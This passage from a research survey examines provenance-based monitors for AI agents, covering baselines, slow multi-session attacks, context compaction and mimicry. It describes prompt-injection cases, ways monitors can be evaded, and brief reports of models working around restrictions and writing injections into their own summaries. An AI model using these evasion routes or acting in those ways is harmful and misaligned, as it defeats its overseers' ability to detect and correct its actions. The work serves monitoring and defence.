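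1. A classifier examines the call's place in the run and the sources of its arguments. One version is a statistical model that learns from 17 measurements of each call and estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and passes it on if the probability is in between. Another version uses combinations of 11 handwritten checks.
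2. An allowlist contains values from earlier benign runs, such as known recipients and account numbers. It lets the call through if these values are familiar and come from sources that the system can verify.
3. A language model judges the remaining calls. It receives the user's request, the proposed call and short extracts from any untrusted text that supplied a value.

If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file contains an unfamiliar account number, the first two layers will probably leave the decision to the third layer, the judge. The judge can determine that the user asked for this payment and that the number appears in an ordinary part of the bill.

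*Agent-Sentry* reports tests on 5,380 traces, 3,299 of them benign and 2,081 containing a successful prompt injection. The traces come from seven agents for jobs such as banking, travel and shopping. A language model generated most of the variety by proposing 757 tasks and rewording them. The version with the statistical model blocked 96.8% of the attacks, allowed 96.4% of the benign runs, and sent only 3.1% of its decisions to the judge.

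Agent-Sentry did less well on two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The benchmarks provided 670 traces from the same seven agents, of which only 126 were benign.

| Learned from | Tested on | Statistical model: benign runs allowed / attacks blocked | Handwritten checks: benign runs allowed / attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | Other tasks in the new dataset | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
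| New dataset | Public benchmarks | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| Public benchmarks | Other runs in the same benchmarks | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| Public benchmarks | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The second row is the most relevant to the third premise. It has the same agents and tools as the first row, but different requests. Users in the new dataset usually gave at least one important detail themselves, such as the account to pay, while those in the public benchmarks told the agent to find everything in a document. Some of the tool sequences were also new. As a result, the statistical model blocked more than a third of the benign runs. Users could easily make the same change in practice once they start trusting an agent with more of the work.

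In the third row, the statistical model improved little even after training on some benchmark runs, which is unsurprising with so few benign examples. Its training data there also included a small part of the new dataset. The last row shows how well the handwritten checks can fit runs they have already processed, not how they would perform on new ones.

These results are also weaker evidence for a stable baseline than they appear, because the classifier learns from labelled attacks as well as benign runs. It might detect familiar kinds of injection without a good model of normal behaviour. The dataset reuses the injection goals of the public benchmarks and pairs them with every new task, so the same goals probably appeared in the classifier's training data.

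With carefully tuned instructions, the judge allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks without the other two layers. The learned patterns therefore added little accuracy, but they reduced the average delay per run from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 and made the system depend less often on a judge that an attacker might manipulate. With untuned instructions, however, the judge allowed only 82.0% of benign runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

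### What the recorded sources leave out

Agent-Sentry checks the source of each argument because the agent itself reports it. If the agent reports copying a value from a trusted source, the system looks for the value in that source's text. Whatever source the agent named, the system also looks for the value in the untrusted text the agent has read. If a named source does not exist, the system treats the origin as unknown.

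These checks work best on copied text and could miss an email that influenced the agent's choice without being copied. *Agent-Sentry* acknowledges that the system still relies on the agent's own report, though less than it would without the checks.

The tests replayed recorded runs, which let the researchers compare every version of the system on the same behaviour. But a replay cannot show what an agent would do after being blocked. The agent might ask the user for help, give up, or look for another way to do the same thing. The last is especially important for self-directed misconduct, since Claude's workarounds in Anthropic's tests began with restrictions of this kind.

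The test was also easier because the researchers kept a benign run only if the agent completed its task. In Yagubyan's experiment, variation in tool order was associated with failure, so discarding failed runs probably removed many of the harmless runs that look least normal. Agent-Sentry also labels a run benign if nothing the agent could read contained an injection, so a run in which the agent completed its task by using an access key without permission would count as good behaviour.

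### One purpose or many

Agent-Sentry limits its claim to agents built for a specific use, such as an email assistant, and excludes general-purpose assistants such as Alexa. It argues that developers usually build agents for particular jobs, and that common jobs involve the same tools, sequences and data sources again and again. This is plausible. The clinic agent, for example, has little reason to do anything except look up symptoms and fetch checklists, so an attempt to search the computer's files would stand out.

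Even an agent with a single purpose can have a broad baseline. In tests on the new dataset, the statistical version of Agent-Sentry allowed 99.4% of benign runs by an office agent but only 91.8% by an agent for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The GitHub agent often needs to act on details from other people's comments, which is also how an injection would reach it. An agent that repairs software may always read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the files, packages and commands change with every repair.

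A general-purpose agent might plan a holiday on Monday and dispute a bill on Tuesday, using different tools and contacting different people. The new activity could cause a false alarm even though the user asked for it. Adding enough varied tasks to the baseline would reduce false alarms, but it could also make an attack look normal, as happened when Xiao and colleagues used a baseline from a real user's computer.

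General-purpose agents do have working habits. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, recorded 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and profiled how each one worked, including whether it asked the user questions, searched the web or ran code to check its answer. A model's profile remained recognisable even when the researchers built it from entirely different tasks. In an earlier test with eight models, a simple classifier was right 92.2% of the time when identifying which of two models had performed a new task.

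A monitor could use such habits to detect that an agent has begun to work in an unfamiliar way, but they would help little in judging a particular action. For example, the fact that an agent usually searches the web before it answers doesn't show whether it should send a salary file to a certain address.

These habits also belong to the model, so a baseline may become outdated when a developer replaces the model, even with one from the same company. On a scale where identical profiles score 1, the Claude models had an average similarity of 0.77, slightly less than the average of 0.80 for pairs drawn from all the models compared, though the GPT-5.6 models averaged 0.93. Song and colleagues also changed some habits just by changing the model's instructions. An operator who updates either the model or its instructions may therefore need to collect new benign runs, even if the agent's job stays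 the same.

One solution may be to give a general-purpose agent a separate baseline for each type of work. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, tried this with an agent that did coding, research, system operations and general assistance. They monitored changes to the agent's own memory, instructions and settings, some of which it has to update in ordinary use. Detectors that used operating-system records flagged much of this legitimate activity, and separate baselines helped only modestly. Dividing the record left 35 to 51 clean runs for each type of work, which may have been too few. Their provenance records could show which process had changed a file, but not whether the change was part of an attack.

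No general method has solved these problems yet. The review *Agent System Operations* (2026) finds that most existing detectors handle only one category of anomaly, such as faults in memory or in communication between agents. It lists detection that works across diverse tasks as a goal for future research.

An organisation can instead give each agent a single job and only the tools it needs. Each agent's baseline is then more likely to hold, but someone has to collect enough runs for every agent and keep all the baselines up to date. For agents that must remain general, it makes more sense to compare an action with the current request than with past behaviour. ARGUS and ProvenanceGuard check whether the request and the available evidence support an action, so they do not treat a task as suspicious merely because it is new.

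Even a narrow agent's baseline needs updating. *Agent-Sentry* proposes adding newly observed runs periodically, but neither its tests nor those of TraceAegis followed an agent for several months to show how often this is needed. False alarms will accumulate as the work changes if updates are rare, but frequent automatic updates may cause the baseline to include misconduct that nobody has noticed, such as an agent's gradual adoption of shortcuts that its instructions forbid. A person could review the new runs first, but would have to identify the harmful ones without the detector's help, since it has no reliable baseline for the new work.

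## Harm spread over long periods and separate sessions

In a low-and-slow attack, an intruder works over a long period in steps that each look minor. Detecting one requires keeping enough history to connect the first step with the last, which is the fourth premise of the argument for borrowing from host intrusion detection. Host detectors try to do this by compressing old activity or linking suspicious periods, but both methods can lose steps. AI agents create further gaps because their sessions end and the software that runs them replaces old text with summaries.

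### Why slow attacks are hard to detect

In one of DARPA's simulated campaigns, an attacker broke into a Linux computer through its web browser and installed programs that did very little at first. A few days later, the attacker used one of them to take over the mail program and scan the network for other machines. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3,119 of the 32.4 million events belonged to the attack, or about 0.01%.

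Taken one at a time, most of these steps look like the ordinary work of a browser or mail program.

Many detectors also divide the record into short periods, called windows, and analyse each one separately. If the windows last 15 minutes, two steps of an attack taken two days apart fall 192 windows apart, so no window contains both.

Records of an intrusion's earlier steps may no longer exist. A busy computer produces millions of events a day, and an operator who deletes them after a week cannot trace an intrusion that began a month ago. A detector that keeps only a summary has the same problem if the summary leaves out the first step.

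Longer windows do not solve this. Cheng and colleagues tried window lengths from 5 to 60 minutes on this campaign and found little difference up to 30 minutes. At 60 minutes their detector missed more of the attack, probably because each window contained so much harmless activity.

### A summary that stays the same size

UNICORN, the 2020 detector for slow intrusions, summarises everything a machine has done since it started, in a form that does not grow with the graph:

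1. It gives each node a label that describes what led to it. The label starts with the node's own type, such as a process or file. UNICORN then adds the types of the incoming events and of the nodes they came from, and repeats this until the label covers three steps back.
2. It counts how often each label occurs.
3. It converts the counts into a list of 2,000 values, called a sketch. Similar counts produce similar sketches.
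4. During training, it takes a sketch at regular intervals and groups the sketches into stages, such as starting up and steady work. It also learns the order of the stages.
5. During monitoring, it raises an alarm if a new sketch fits neither the current stage nor one that can follow it.

The labels help with steps that look minor because an event's label depends on its context. *UNICORN* reports a test on 125 recordings of harmless everyday tasks, such as checking email and watching videos. The detector wrongly flagged 96 of the recordings when its labels covered one step back, but only two when they covered three steps.

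A machine's normal behaviour also changes over time, so UNICORN gradually gives less weight to old events:

*w* = *e*^(−*λ*Δ*t*)

Here *w* is the weight of an event, Δ*t* is how much the graph has grown since the event, and *λ* is the rate of forgetting. Old events keep their full weight if they are connected to current activity. An intruder can wait for weeks but eventually has to use something left behind, such as an installed program, which connects the old events to the new ones. The exception for connected events seems to reach only as far back as the labels do, so a chain of more than three steps could still fade. MORSE's suspicion scores fade within seconds unless a program is already suspect.

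In tests on a server that builds software, UNICORN did poorly both when it never forgot (*λ* = 0) and when it forgot almost immediately (*λ* = 1). It worked well when it forgot slowly, with *λ* at about 0.02. Memory use stayed at about 680 megabytes.

UNICORN does not update its model of normal behavior after training, because an intruder who moved slowly enough could otherwise shift the model until it classified the attack as normal. The model therefore goes out of date unless someone retrains it on clean data.

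On the DARPA datasets, UNICORN found every attack, with a precision of at least 98%. Of two attacks that its designers staged against the build server, it detected 96% of the runs of one and 80% of the other, with precision of 85% and 75%. The designers suggest that these attacks were harder to detect because the attacker already knew the target, whereas the DARPA attackers had to explore theirs first. A patient intruder might have the same advantage. Each of these experiments lasted three days, so they do not show how the summary would perform over several months.

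An alarm from UNICORN also applies to the whole graph. Cheng and colleagues point out that the analyst may then have to search millions of events to find the attack.

### Linking suspicious windows

KAIROS, Cheng and colleagues' detector, looks for connections between windows. It keeps a short numerical summary of each node's history, so it does not need the whole graph in memory. Like Velox, it gives an event a high anomaly score if it predicts the event's type badly, but it uses these summaries to make its predictions.

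Every 15 minutes, KAIROS lists the suspicious nodes in the latest window. A listed node must be rare in normal activity and attached to an event with an unusually high score. If two windows share a suspicious node, KAIROS puts them in the same queue, even if they are days apart. It then multiplies the scores of the windows in the queue. For example, three windows with scores of 2, 3 and 2 would have a combined score of 12, enough to pass an alarm threshold of 10 that none of them would reach alone.

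In the DARPA campaign, one of the installed programs was active both during the break-in and days later, so it could link the two periods. KAIROS reduced the 32.4 million events to a graph of 20 nodes and about 30 edges that covered most of the attack.

Keeping a history of each node can also make a detector look worse than it is. In another DARPA campaign, the attacker exploited a web server and then moved on, while the server continued to handle ordinary requests. KAIROS kept treating the server as suspicious, which added nine false alarms under the dataset's labels. Cheng and colleagues argue that these alarms were justified because an operator should not trust a server that an attacker has controlled.

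Many other systems come with little explanation of how they connect windows. *SoK*, the October 2026 review of how host detectors handle time, describes one that uses 15-minute windows, although the attack steps in its own test were 45 to 75 minutes apart. Its designers left the linking to a separate, unspecified security product. Other systems carry information forward in learned summaries, caches or a language model's memory, but the review found almost none whose designers state what this information implies about the order of events.

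None of the 52 papers the review checked states when its conclusions would still hold if records were late or missing, and the review found the same gap for tampered records. If a detector finds no sign of an attack's first step, either the step never happened or its record is missing. A detector that always assumes the step never happened is relying on a complete record, and the review argues that its designers should say so.

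### Carrying findings forward

*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents ANCHOR, which links 15-minute windows, the same length KAIROS uses, and then uses a language model to investigate them. Unlike KAIROS, it links windows by rare combinations of a node and its role. For example, a file that programs often read but almost never run would be rare in the role of a running program. ANCHOR also uses a separate threshold for each type of event. When the researchers replaced these two features with KAIROS's simpler measure of rarity and a single threshold, the number of harmless windows flagged on one dataset rose from 0 to 124 out of 177.

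If two linked windows are no more than about 30 minutes apart, ANCHOR adds the quiet windows between them. The language model then examines the activity around each process in turn. It receives descriptions of what is normal on that network and a cache of findings from earlier windows, and rates the activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. ANCHOR further checks merely suspicious activity against records of the files, programs and addresses involved.

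Only activity whose final rating is highly suspicious enters the cache, which prevents a doubtful early judgement from influencing all the later ones. In a slow attack, however, a first step that looked harmless at the time will not be in the cache when a later step would have revealed its purpose.

ANCHOR's reports were more complete than those of OCR-APT, an earlier system that also uses a language model. When both used the same model on one DARPA dataset, ANCHOR's report included 14 of 16 known traces of the attack, such as file names and network addresses, and OCR-APT's included 7. ANCHOR assigned only 6 of the 16 to the correct stage of the attack, and OCR-APT assigned 4. Most of ANCHOR's improvement came from the descriptions of normal activity, though the cache also contributed. Investigating a day's records cost $0.67 on this dataset and $1.31 on another.

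On the dataset with the browser and mail attack, ANCHOR still missed three of ten attack windows. One contained little visible activity. The other two contained obvious attack steps, but the attacker had switched to different programs and files, so there was no shared rare combination to link them to the earlier windows. A search through the full graph might have connected them if the old programs had fetched or started the new ones.

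Zheng, He and colleagues also reran KAIROS on this dataset after correcting the labels, and it found only three of the ten attack windows. Cheng and colleagues had reported that it found all nine of the windows they labelled. The number of attack windows barely changed, so the corrections may not fully explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the difference is a reason to be cautious about KAIROS's original results on slow attacks.

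### Labels on what an agent leaves behind

An agent's actions can also take effect long after its program has closed, as when a coding agent writes a script that the operating system runs every night. AgentSight would probably miss the connection between the agent and the nightly run, because it follows only the agent program's descendants and matches their actions to replies from the model within half a second. NeuroTaint can carry source labels from one session to the next, but it works from the agent's log, which would not include the nightly run.

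AgentLoupe, the monitor that Bao and colleagues built, instead attaches labels to the things an agent touches. It reads the traffic between the agent and the model on the user's machine and gives each new prompt a label, which spreads inside the kernel as follows:

- When a labelled process starts another process, the new one inherits the label.
- When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with that file. Any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label.
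- When a labelled process sends data over a connection, the label can pass to the process that receives it.

The nightly script would therefore carry the label of the prompt that led the agent to write it, and the process that ran the script would receive the same label.

To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and records a link to any older label the agent has picked up from a file. It does not let an older label replace a newer one, or a label from one session replace a label in another. When it blocks a replacement, it still records the link so that an investigator can follow it later.

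Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two staged attacks. In the first, an agent wrote files that caused a system service to start a program later, outside the agent's process tree. The program opened a network connection, which AgentLoupe traced back to the request that led the agent to write the files. In the second, an agent saved a harmful instruction in a file that agents read at the start of a session. In a later session, an agent followed the instruction after the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe traced the resulting action through the file to the earlier session.

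The two recordings were short, with 165 and 126 log entries. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both connections, but they leave a direct comparison to future work.

AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the running time when the agent studied a repository, 7.7% when it compiled a program and 8.0% when it wrote code. Most of the added time went to spreading the labels. AgentLoupe's error rates have not been measured, and they matter more over long periods because a labelled file can pass its label to every program that opens it. Operators can set labels to expire, but an attack that outlasts the expiry time would lose its link to the original prompt.

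### Agent-Warden and marks that disappear

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, describe a simpler monitor. Each process or file either has a mark or does not, and the mark means that the agent may have influenced it. Four rules govern how the marks spread:

1. A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
2. A file receives the mark when a marked process writes to it, and keeps the mark if someone renames the file.
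3. A process receives the mark when it reads a marked file.
4. When a marked process ends, the process that started it receives the mark.

The last rule covers short-lived helper programs. It is deliberately cautious and marks the parent process even if the parent never used the helper's results. Suppose a backup service starts a helper that reads one file written by the agent. When the helper ends, the whole service receives the mark, and so does every file it writes from then on. This is dependency explosion again, and it grows worse the longer the service runs.

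In the main test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated monitoring program read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in every run, with 30 runs for each of its two versions on each of two computers. A log kept by the agent's own software ended before the monitoring program read the file. In a separate test with rapid bursts of processes and file operations, Agent-Warden increased the running time by 0.2% to 3.5%.

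The longest delay Cui and colleagues show is just over a minute. Agent-Warden also keeps its file marks in the computer's memory, so a restart erases them and a memory shortage can too. Storing the marks on disk would avoid this but would be somewhat slower, and the researchers have not built that version. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel tables too, and Bao and colleagues do not report a test across a restart. Neither monitor has therefore been shown to follow a campaign lasting days or weeks, although attaching history to files seems well suited to doing so.

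Agent-Warden's marks also do not identify the prompt that caused an action, so an investigator would still need the agent's own records.

### When a summary replaces the agent's history

An agent can lose its history even within one session. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a run approaches that limit, the agent's software usually uses a model to summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction.

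Linking the summary to everything it covers brings the false links back into the provenance graph, but without any links to its sources, a backward search stops at the summary. The summary may also mix the user's words with text from web pages, emails and the model itself, without showing who wrote what.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects permissions. Some security systems, such as Progent, use the user's request to decide what the agent may do. The paper reports 1,108 automatic compactions in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the software inserted the summary as if it were a message from the user. A system that derives permissions from the latest user message would therefore use text that a model had written, partly from outside sources.

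In one experiment, the user told the agent which account to pay, and a document from an outsider gave a different one. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, permissions derived from that summary allowed a payment to the outsider's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When a stronger model derived the permissions, they allowed it in 59% of cases. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

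These results apply to a modified version of Progent that derives new permissions for each request. Progent normally sets permissions once, at the start of a session, so a later summary could not change them. But in sessions with two tasks, the agent then completed the second task only 7 times out of 60. The researchers tested the modified version because the agent completed the second task 41 times with it.

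Better summaries would solve only part of the problem. Recent models nearly always flagged planted instructions when they summarised them, but they rarely flagged false information. Fei and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any system that has only the text to go on:

*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*

The left side is the difference between how often the system accepts a genuine record and how often it accepts a forged one. On the right, *d* measures how much the two kinds of text differ statistically, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). If a forgery looks exactly like a genuine record, *d* is 0 and the system must accept both equally often.

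One remedy is to preserve the user's messages word for word. The software attaches an authentication code to each message when it arrives and passes the messages unchanged to the permission system, while the agent still works from a summary of the history. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the permission system allows nothing. In 40 test runs with attacks, when the agent was reading the summary, seven harmful actions succeeded without this protection and none succeeded with it. The check took less than half a millisecond per request.

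It cannot help when the user leaves a detail to a document, such as the account number on a bill.

OpenAI has made a related change to Codex, whose reviewer checks the agent's actions against what the user authorised. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer has treated summaries as the assistant's words. When Fei and colleagues tested both versions with altered summaries, the earlier one approved 5 of 33 harmful actions and the new one approved none.

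Summaries can also cause problems without an outsider's involvement. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user's report that a summary presented the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user. They also cite an OpenAI report about a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. If a monitor kept only the summary in the first case, an investigator would find an apparent approval and be unable to tell that the user never gave it.

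The same risk exists when an agent saves notes for later sessions. Fei and colleagues cite Louck's proof that a note's true source can become impossible to establish from its content or recorded history, for example after the agent summarises it. Louck concludes that the software must attach the source when it saves the note. Fei and colleagues have not yet measured how permissions change when an agent reads such notes in a later session.

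## Harmful actions that resemble normal work

The fifth premise of the argument for borrowing from host intrusion detection is that harmful behaviour looks different from normal work, even when someone has a reason to disguise it. On ordinary computers, several detectors have withstood a well-known attempt at disguise, but researchers have seldom tested them against an opponent who adapts to the detector. The premise is harder to satisfy for AI agents, because an agent can do harm with access its user gave it and may have nothing to disguise.

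### Disguise, false records and ordinary-looking harm

Mimicry means making harmful activity resemble normal activity so that a detector scores it as benign. On the office computer, the log would still accurately record everything the malicious program did, but the program would behave enough like ordinary software that the detector wouldn't flag it.

Unlike mimicry, tampering changes the record, so an attacker who can delete the entry for the malicious download does not need to behave normally. *SoK* treats mimicry as control over behaviour and tampering as control over evidence, which can range from altering a file's dates to controlling every recorder. A trusted kernel protects only against tampering, since it records disguised actions as faithfully as any others. Researchers sometimes mix the two. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) includes changes to raw audit data in its description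 of mimicry, although its threat model assumes that nobody can alter the log.

Some harmful actions resemble normal work without being disguised. Suppose a payroll clerk emails the salary document to the bank every month. If the clerk sends it to a friend instead, the program, file and order of events are the same as usual, and only the address differs. If the clerk sends the bank a document with one false figure, the address is the same too. A detector that examines more of the graph might catch a disguised action, but it cannot distinguish between two actions whose graphs are identical.

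### The dispute over an attack from 2023

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that an attacker could consistently evade a range of provenance graph detectors on public datasets without changing the underlying attack. Mimicry, which disguises an attack as normal activity, had already defeated an older generation of detectors that examined short sequences of system calls. In 2018, Han and colleagues had called provenance graph analysis the "ultimate means towards achieving complete security coverage" and expected the long chains in a graph to make mimicry much harder.

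Researchers disagree about how widely that result applies. *R-CAID* (Goyal, Wang and Bates, 2024) concludes that "virtually all" leading graph detectors are vulnerable. Others argue that the attack works only on detectors that, like UNICORN, judge a whole graph or a large part of it. According to *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the study that introduced Velox, which judges each edge separately, tested the 2023 attack on several recent detectors and found that those judging single nodes or edges were largely unaffected. Wang and colleagues, who designed CAPTAIN, report that a similar test had no effect on their system and that Flash, which judges nodes, resisted "to some extent". They attribute CAPTAIN's result partly to its using explicit rules instead of a learned model of normal behaviour.

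Yang and colleagues ran the attack against their own detector, ProvFusion, which gives every node three scores. One measures how unusual the node's name or address is, another how unusual its pattern of connections is, and the third how implausible its interactions are. Seven tests combine these scores in different ways, and ProvFusion flags a node if at least four of them agree. A malicious node that looks normal on one score can stand out on another. In one DARPA dataset, ProvFusion found a malicious download that Velox also caught but Magic missed, because the activity around it resembled the ordinary handling of temporary files. It also found a malicious network connection whose interactions looked ordinary, which Velox missed but Magic caught from the connection's position in the graph.

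Requiring scores to agree can cause a detector to miss an attack. ProvFusion detected 16 of the 17 attack campaigns in its nine datasets. In the one it missed, a malicious node scored 0.994 out of 1 for its connections but only about 0.4 on each of the other two scores. Yang and colleagues say the attack had in effect imitated normal names and interactions, though they think a slightly lower threshold would have caught it.

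Against the 2023 attack at three increasing strengths, ProvFusion found 24, 23 and 22 malicious nodes and raised 9, 31 and 34 false alarms. The paper's text says all the malicious nodes found originally were still detected, but its results table shows that two were lost. The rise in false alarms was the larger effect, and precision fell from 73% at the lowest strength to 39% at the highest. However, a measure of how well ProvFusion ranks suspicious nodes stayed between 0.92 and its maximum of 1, so an analyst who started at the top of the list would probably still have found the attack.

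In these tests, the 2023 attack had little power over a kind of detector it was not designed to defeat, so the results don't show how such detectors would fare against an attacker who studied them first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on whole-subgraph detectors are "not directly suitable" for evaluating systems like theirs, and they describe designing an adaptive attack as the next challenge. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban also point out that earlier evasion methods largely overlooked advanced single-node detectors.

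### Training on altered graphs

Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *MirGuard* that node-level detectors are more fragile than the tests of the 2023 attack suggest. They set out to build a detector whose output stays stable when someone alters part of the graph.

During training, MirGuard makes altered copies of graphs of normal activity by adding or removing nodes and edges and by swapping features between nodes of the same type. The copies have to remain plausible. For example, MirGuard never adds an edge directly from a file to a network connection, because a process has to read the file and send the data. A neural network then learns to give two copies of the same graph similar numerical representations and unrelated graphs different ones. This is meant to make the network ignore small local changes and rely on what stays the same.

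MirGuard groups the representations of normal activity into clusters. Its anomaly score for a new item is

*score* = (distance to the nearest cluster centre) / (average such distance in training)

An item that is three times as far from its nearest centre as the average training example scores 3. MirGuard raises an alarm if the score exceeds a set threshold.

Sang and colleagues compared MirGuard with three other detectors of single nodes by altering a growing share of the graph. When they changed the graph's structure during monitoring, the F1 scores fell as follows:

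| Detector | No change | 10% altered | 20% altered | 50% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatrace | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.749 | 0.489 |
| Magic | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.533 |
| Flash | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.759 | 0.657 |
| MirGuard | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.887 |

Changes to node features did less damage. With half of them altered, Magic scored 0.920 and MirGuard 0.963. Changes to the training data could be as harmful as changes during monitoring. When the researchers altered half of the training graph's structure, Flash fell to 0.522, while MirGuard scored 0.899.

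The losses at 10% suggest that judging single nodes does not give enough protection. However, Sang and colleagues edited the graphs directly instead of carrying out disguised attacks on a running computer. They acknowledge that a real attacker would struggle to make large changes without leaving traces. MirGuard also had an advantage because it had trained on the same general kinds of change that the test applied, and the test included no changes chosen specifically to defeat it.

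The scores are probably too high. The dataset that matches these figures has 12,846 abnormal nodes under the labels used for MirGuard, but only 68 malicious nodes under the stricter labels in Yang and colleagues' study. With the stricter labels, Magic found 22 of the 68 and raised about 16,500 false alarms, which gives an F1 score close to zero. The table is therefore better evidence of how much each detector's score fell than of how accurate any of them was.

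### Checking behaviour against identity

ProvAgent looks for a mismatch between what something is and what it does. Despite its name, it monitors computers, and the agents in question are language models that investigate its alerts. Many earlier detectors distinguish only broad types, such as processes and files. But a web server called nginx and a small utility called cat are both processes, and one spends its time answering network requests while the other reads files. ProvAgent defines identity more narrowly, by a process's name, a file's name or a connection's port number. It then works in three steps:

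1. A neural network converts each node's behaviour into a list of numbers. It learns to place nodes with the same identity close together and nodes with different identities far apart.
2. For each identity, ProvAgent calculates the centre of the harmless examples and a radius that contains nearly all of them. With the best setting, 2% fall outside.
3. It flags a new node if the node lies outside the radius for its own identity, or if the centre of another identity is closer.

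An analyst can therefore learn from an alert that a process named nginx is behaving like a file-search program. Yan and colleagues argue that this also makes mimicry harder, because ordinary activity added to a malicious process may be typical of a different program and so increase the mismatch.

The ProvAgent paper repeats the 2023 attack on one DARPA dataset and reports that the detector's performance stayed stable, but it gives the results only in a chart. As with ProvFusion, the test is limited because it reused the published attack without adapting it to the detector. An attacker who knew that identity mattered would presumably try to act in keeping with it. ProvAgent already confuses some harmless programs that have similar patterns of system calls, such as mv, which moves files, and sleep, which only waits.

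Identity was also a weak signal when no one tried to evade detection. On the same dataset, ProvAgent's detector found 19 malicious nodes, missed 53 and raised 1,941 false alarms, so about one alert in 100 was correct. Magic found 63 malicious nodes but raised 79,766 false alarms. Yan and colleagues rely on the investigating agents to discard the false alarms and search for what the detector missed.

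### Tracing behaviour to its root cause

R-CAID relies on evidence from the part of an attack that the attacker can no longer change. In one of DARPA's simulated campaigns, a user running a vulnerable copy of Firefox visited a hijacked website. The attacker took control of Firefox, gained full privileges on the machine and took over the remote-login server. The attacker could then make the login server behave much as usual, but its history still led back to the browser, which is a strange origin for a login server's actions.

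Many graph detectors lose that history because they describe each node by combining information only from neighbours within a fixed number of steps. Goyal and colleagues, who designed R-CAID, call this the "curse of locality". Increasing the number of steps does not help, because the detectors' neural networks become difficult to train beyond about four steps.

R-CAID instead finds each node's root causes while it builds the graph. It defines a root cause as a node whose first recorded event influenced another node, so the record contains no earlier cause for it. R-CAID then links every node directly to its root causes, however distant they are, and includes them in the node's description. It leaves out causes shared by almost everything, such as a standard system library, because they don't help tell nodes apart. The detector can then check whether a process behaves as descendants of Firefox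 and that website normally do.

An intruder can imitate a legitimate program after getting in but, as Goyal and colleagues put it, cannot go back and change how it got in. To stay hidden, an intruder that entered through a browser would have to do only what processes descended from a browser normally do, which might not be enough to complete the attack.

Goyal and colleagues tested this against an opponent with full knowledge of R-CAID's configuration, training data and test data, which is a much harder test than repeating the 2023 attack. On one DARPA dataset, R-CAID's AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. Across the attacks, the share of malicious processes it detected ranged from 52%, with no false alarms, to 100%, with 10% of harmless processes wrongly flagged.

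Of the systems described here, R-CAID has the best evidence of resisting attackers who adapt. It needs a complete record, because a missing event can disconnect a process from its true root cause. It also needs the root cause to look out of place given the activity that follows, which is usually the case with an intruder but may not be with an insider.

### Intruders and agents with legitimate access

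An intruder starts without the access needed to do harm. In the DARPA campaigns, attackers had to exploit a browser or server, install programs, raise their privileges and explore the network. Each step gave a detector another chance to catch the attacker, even if the final theft looked like an ordinary file transfer. Yan and colleagues similarly note in their threat model that an attacker may imitate normal behaviour but must still interact with files, processes and connections to reach the goal, which leaves a trail.

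An AI agent starts with much of that access, and in this way is more like the payroll clerk than the attacker who hijacked the browser. A coding agent can read the repository, run commands, contact outside services and perhaps use its owner's keys. If it misuses one of those keys, there may be no break-in or new program to detect, and the harmful part may be a single tool call with an unusual destination.

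This resemblance weakens each of the three defences, though they were tested on records from ordinary computers, so how well they would work on agents has to be inferred. The user's request may be the root cause of an agent's misconduct as well as its useful work. The agent's identity is uninformative if "coding agent" covers everything from reading documentation to changing a server's settings. Stable representations help when someone adds misleading activity to a harmful run, but they help less when the harmful run already has the same shape as a harmless one.

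A hijacked agent falls between the two cases. The outsider has to get text in front of the agent, so there is a point of entry, as in an ordinary intrusion. After that, the attack uses access the agent already has. Root-cause analysis could in principle trace the opening of a key file back to a comment on a web page. But while an ordinary computer records that Firefox started a process, a comment's influence on a model's decision usually has to be inferred. Tracing an action to outside text also wouldn't show that it was harmful, since harmless actions, such as paying a bill, can begin that way too.

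An organisation can recover some of the advantage it has over intruders by giving the agent less access. If a coding agent has no keys to outside services, it must obtain them before it can misuse them, and a monitor can look for that step.

### Evasion sorted by premise

Mimicry threatens the fifth premise, but publicly discussed ways of evading a monitor can defeat any of the six. The table lists one type of evasion for each premise, with the nearest published measurement. Some of the measurements come from host detectors, and not all involved an opponent.

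| Premise | Kind of evasion | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The record is complete and honest | Someone removes or falsifies entries, or acts where nothing is recording. | Under stress tests with no opponent, four host recorders lost 90% to 100% of events in most cases. |
| Edges track real influence | Outside text changes what an agent does without leaving recognisable wording in the action. | On 40 agent scenarios of this kind, FIDES flagged 17 and NeuroTaint 37. |
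| Normal behaviour is stable enough to learn | Harmful activity enters the data from which a detector learns what is normal. | Altering half the structure of the training graph reduced the host detector Flash's F1 score from 0.972 to 0.522. |
| History lasts long enough | Someone spreads the harm over more time or more sessions than the monitor can connect. | ANCHOR missed three of ten attack windows in a slow intrusion on a host. |
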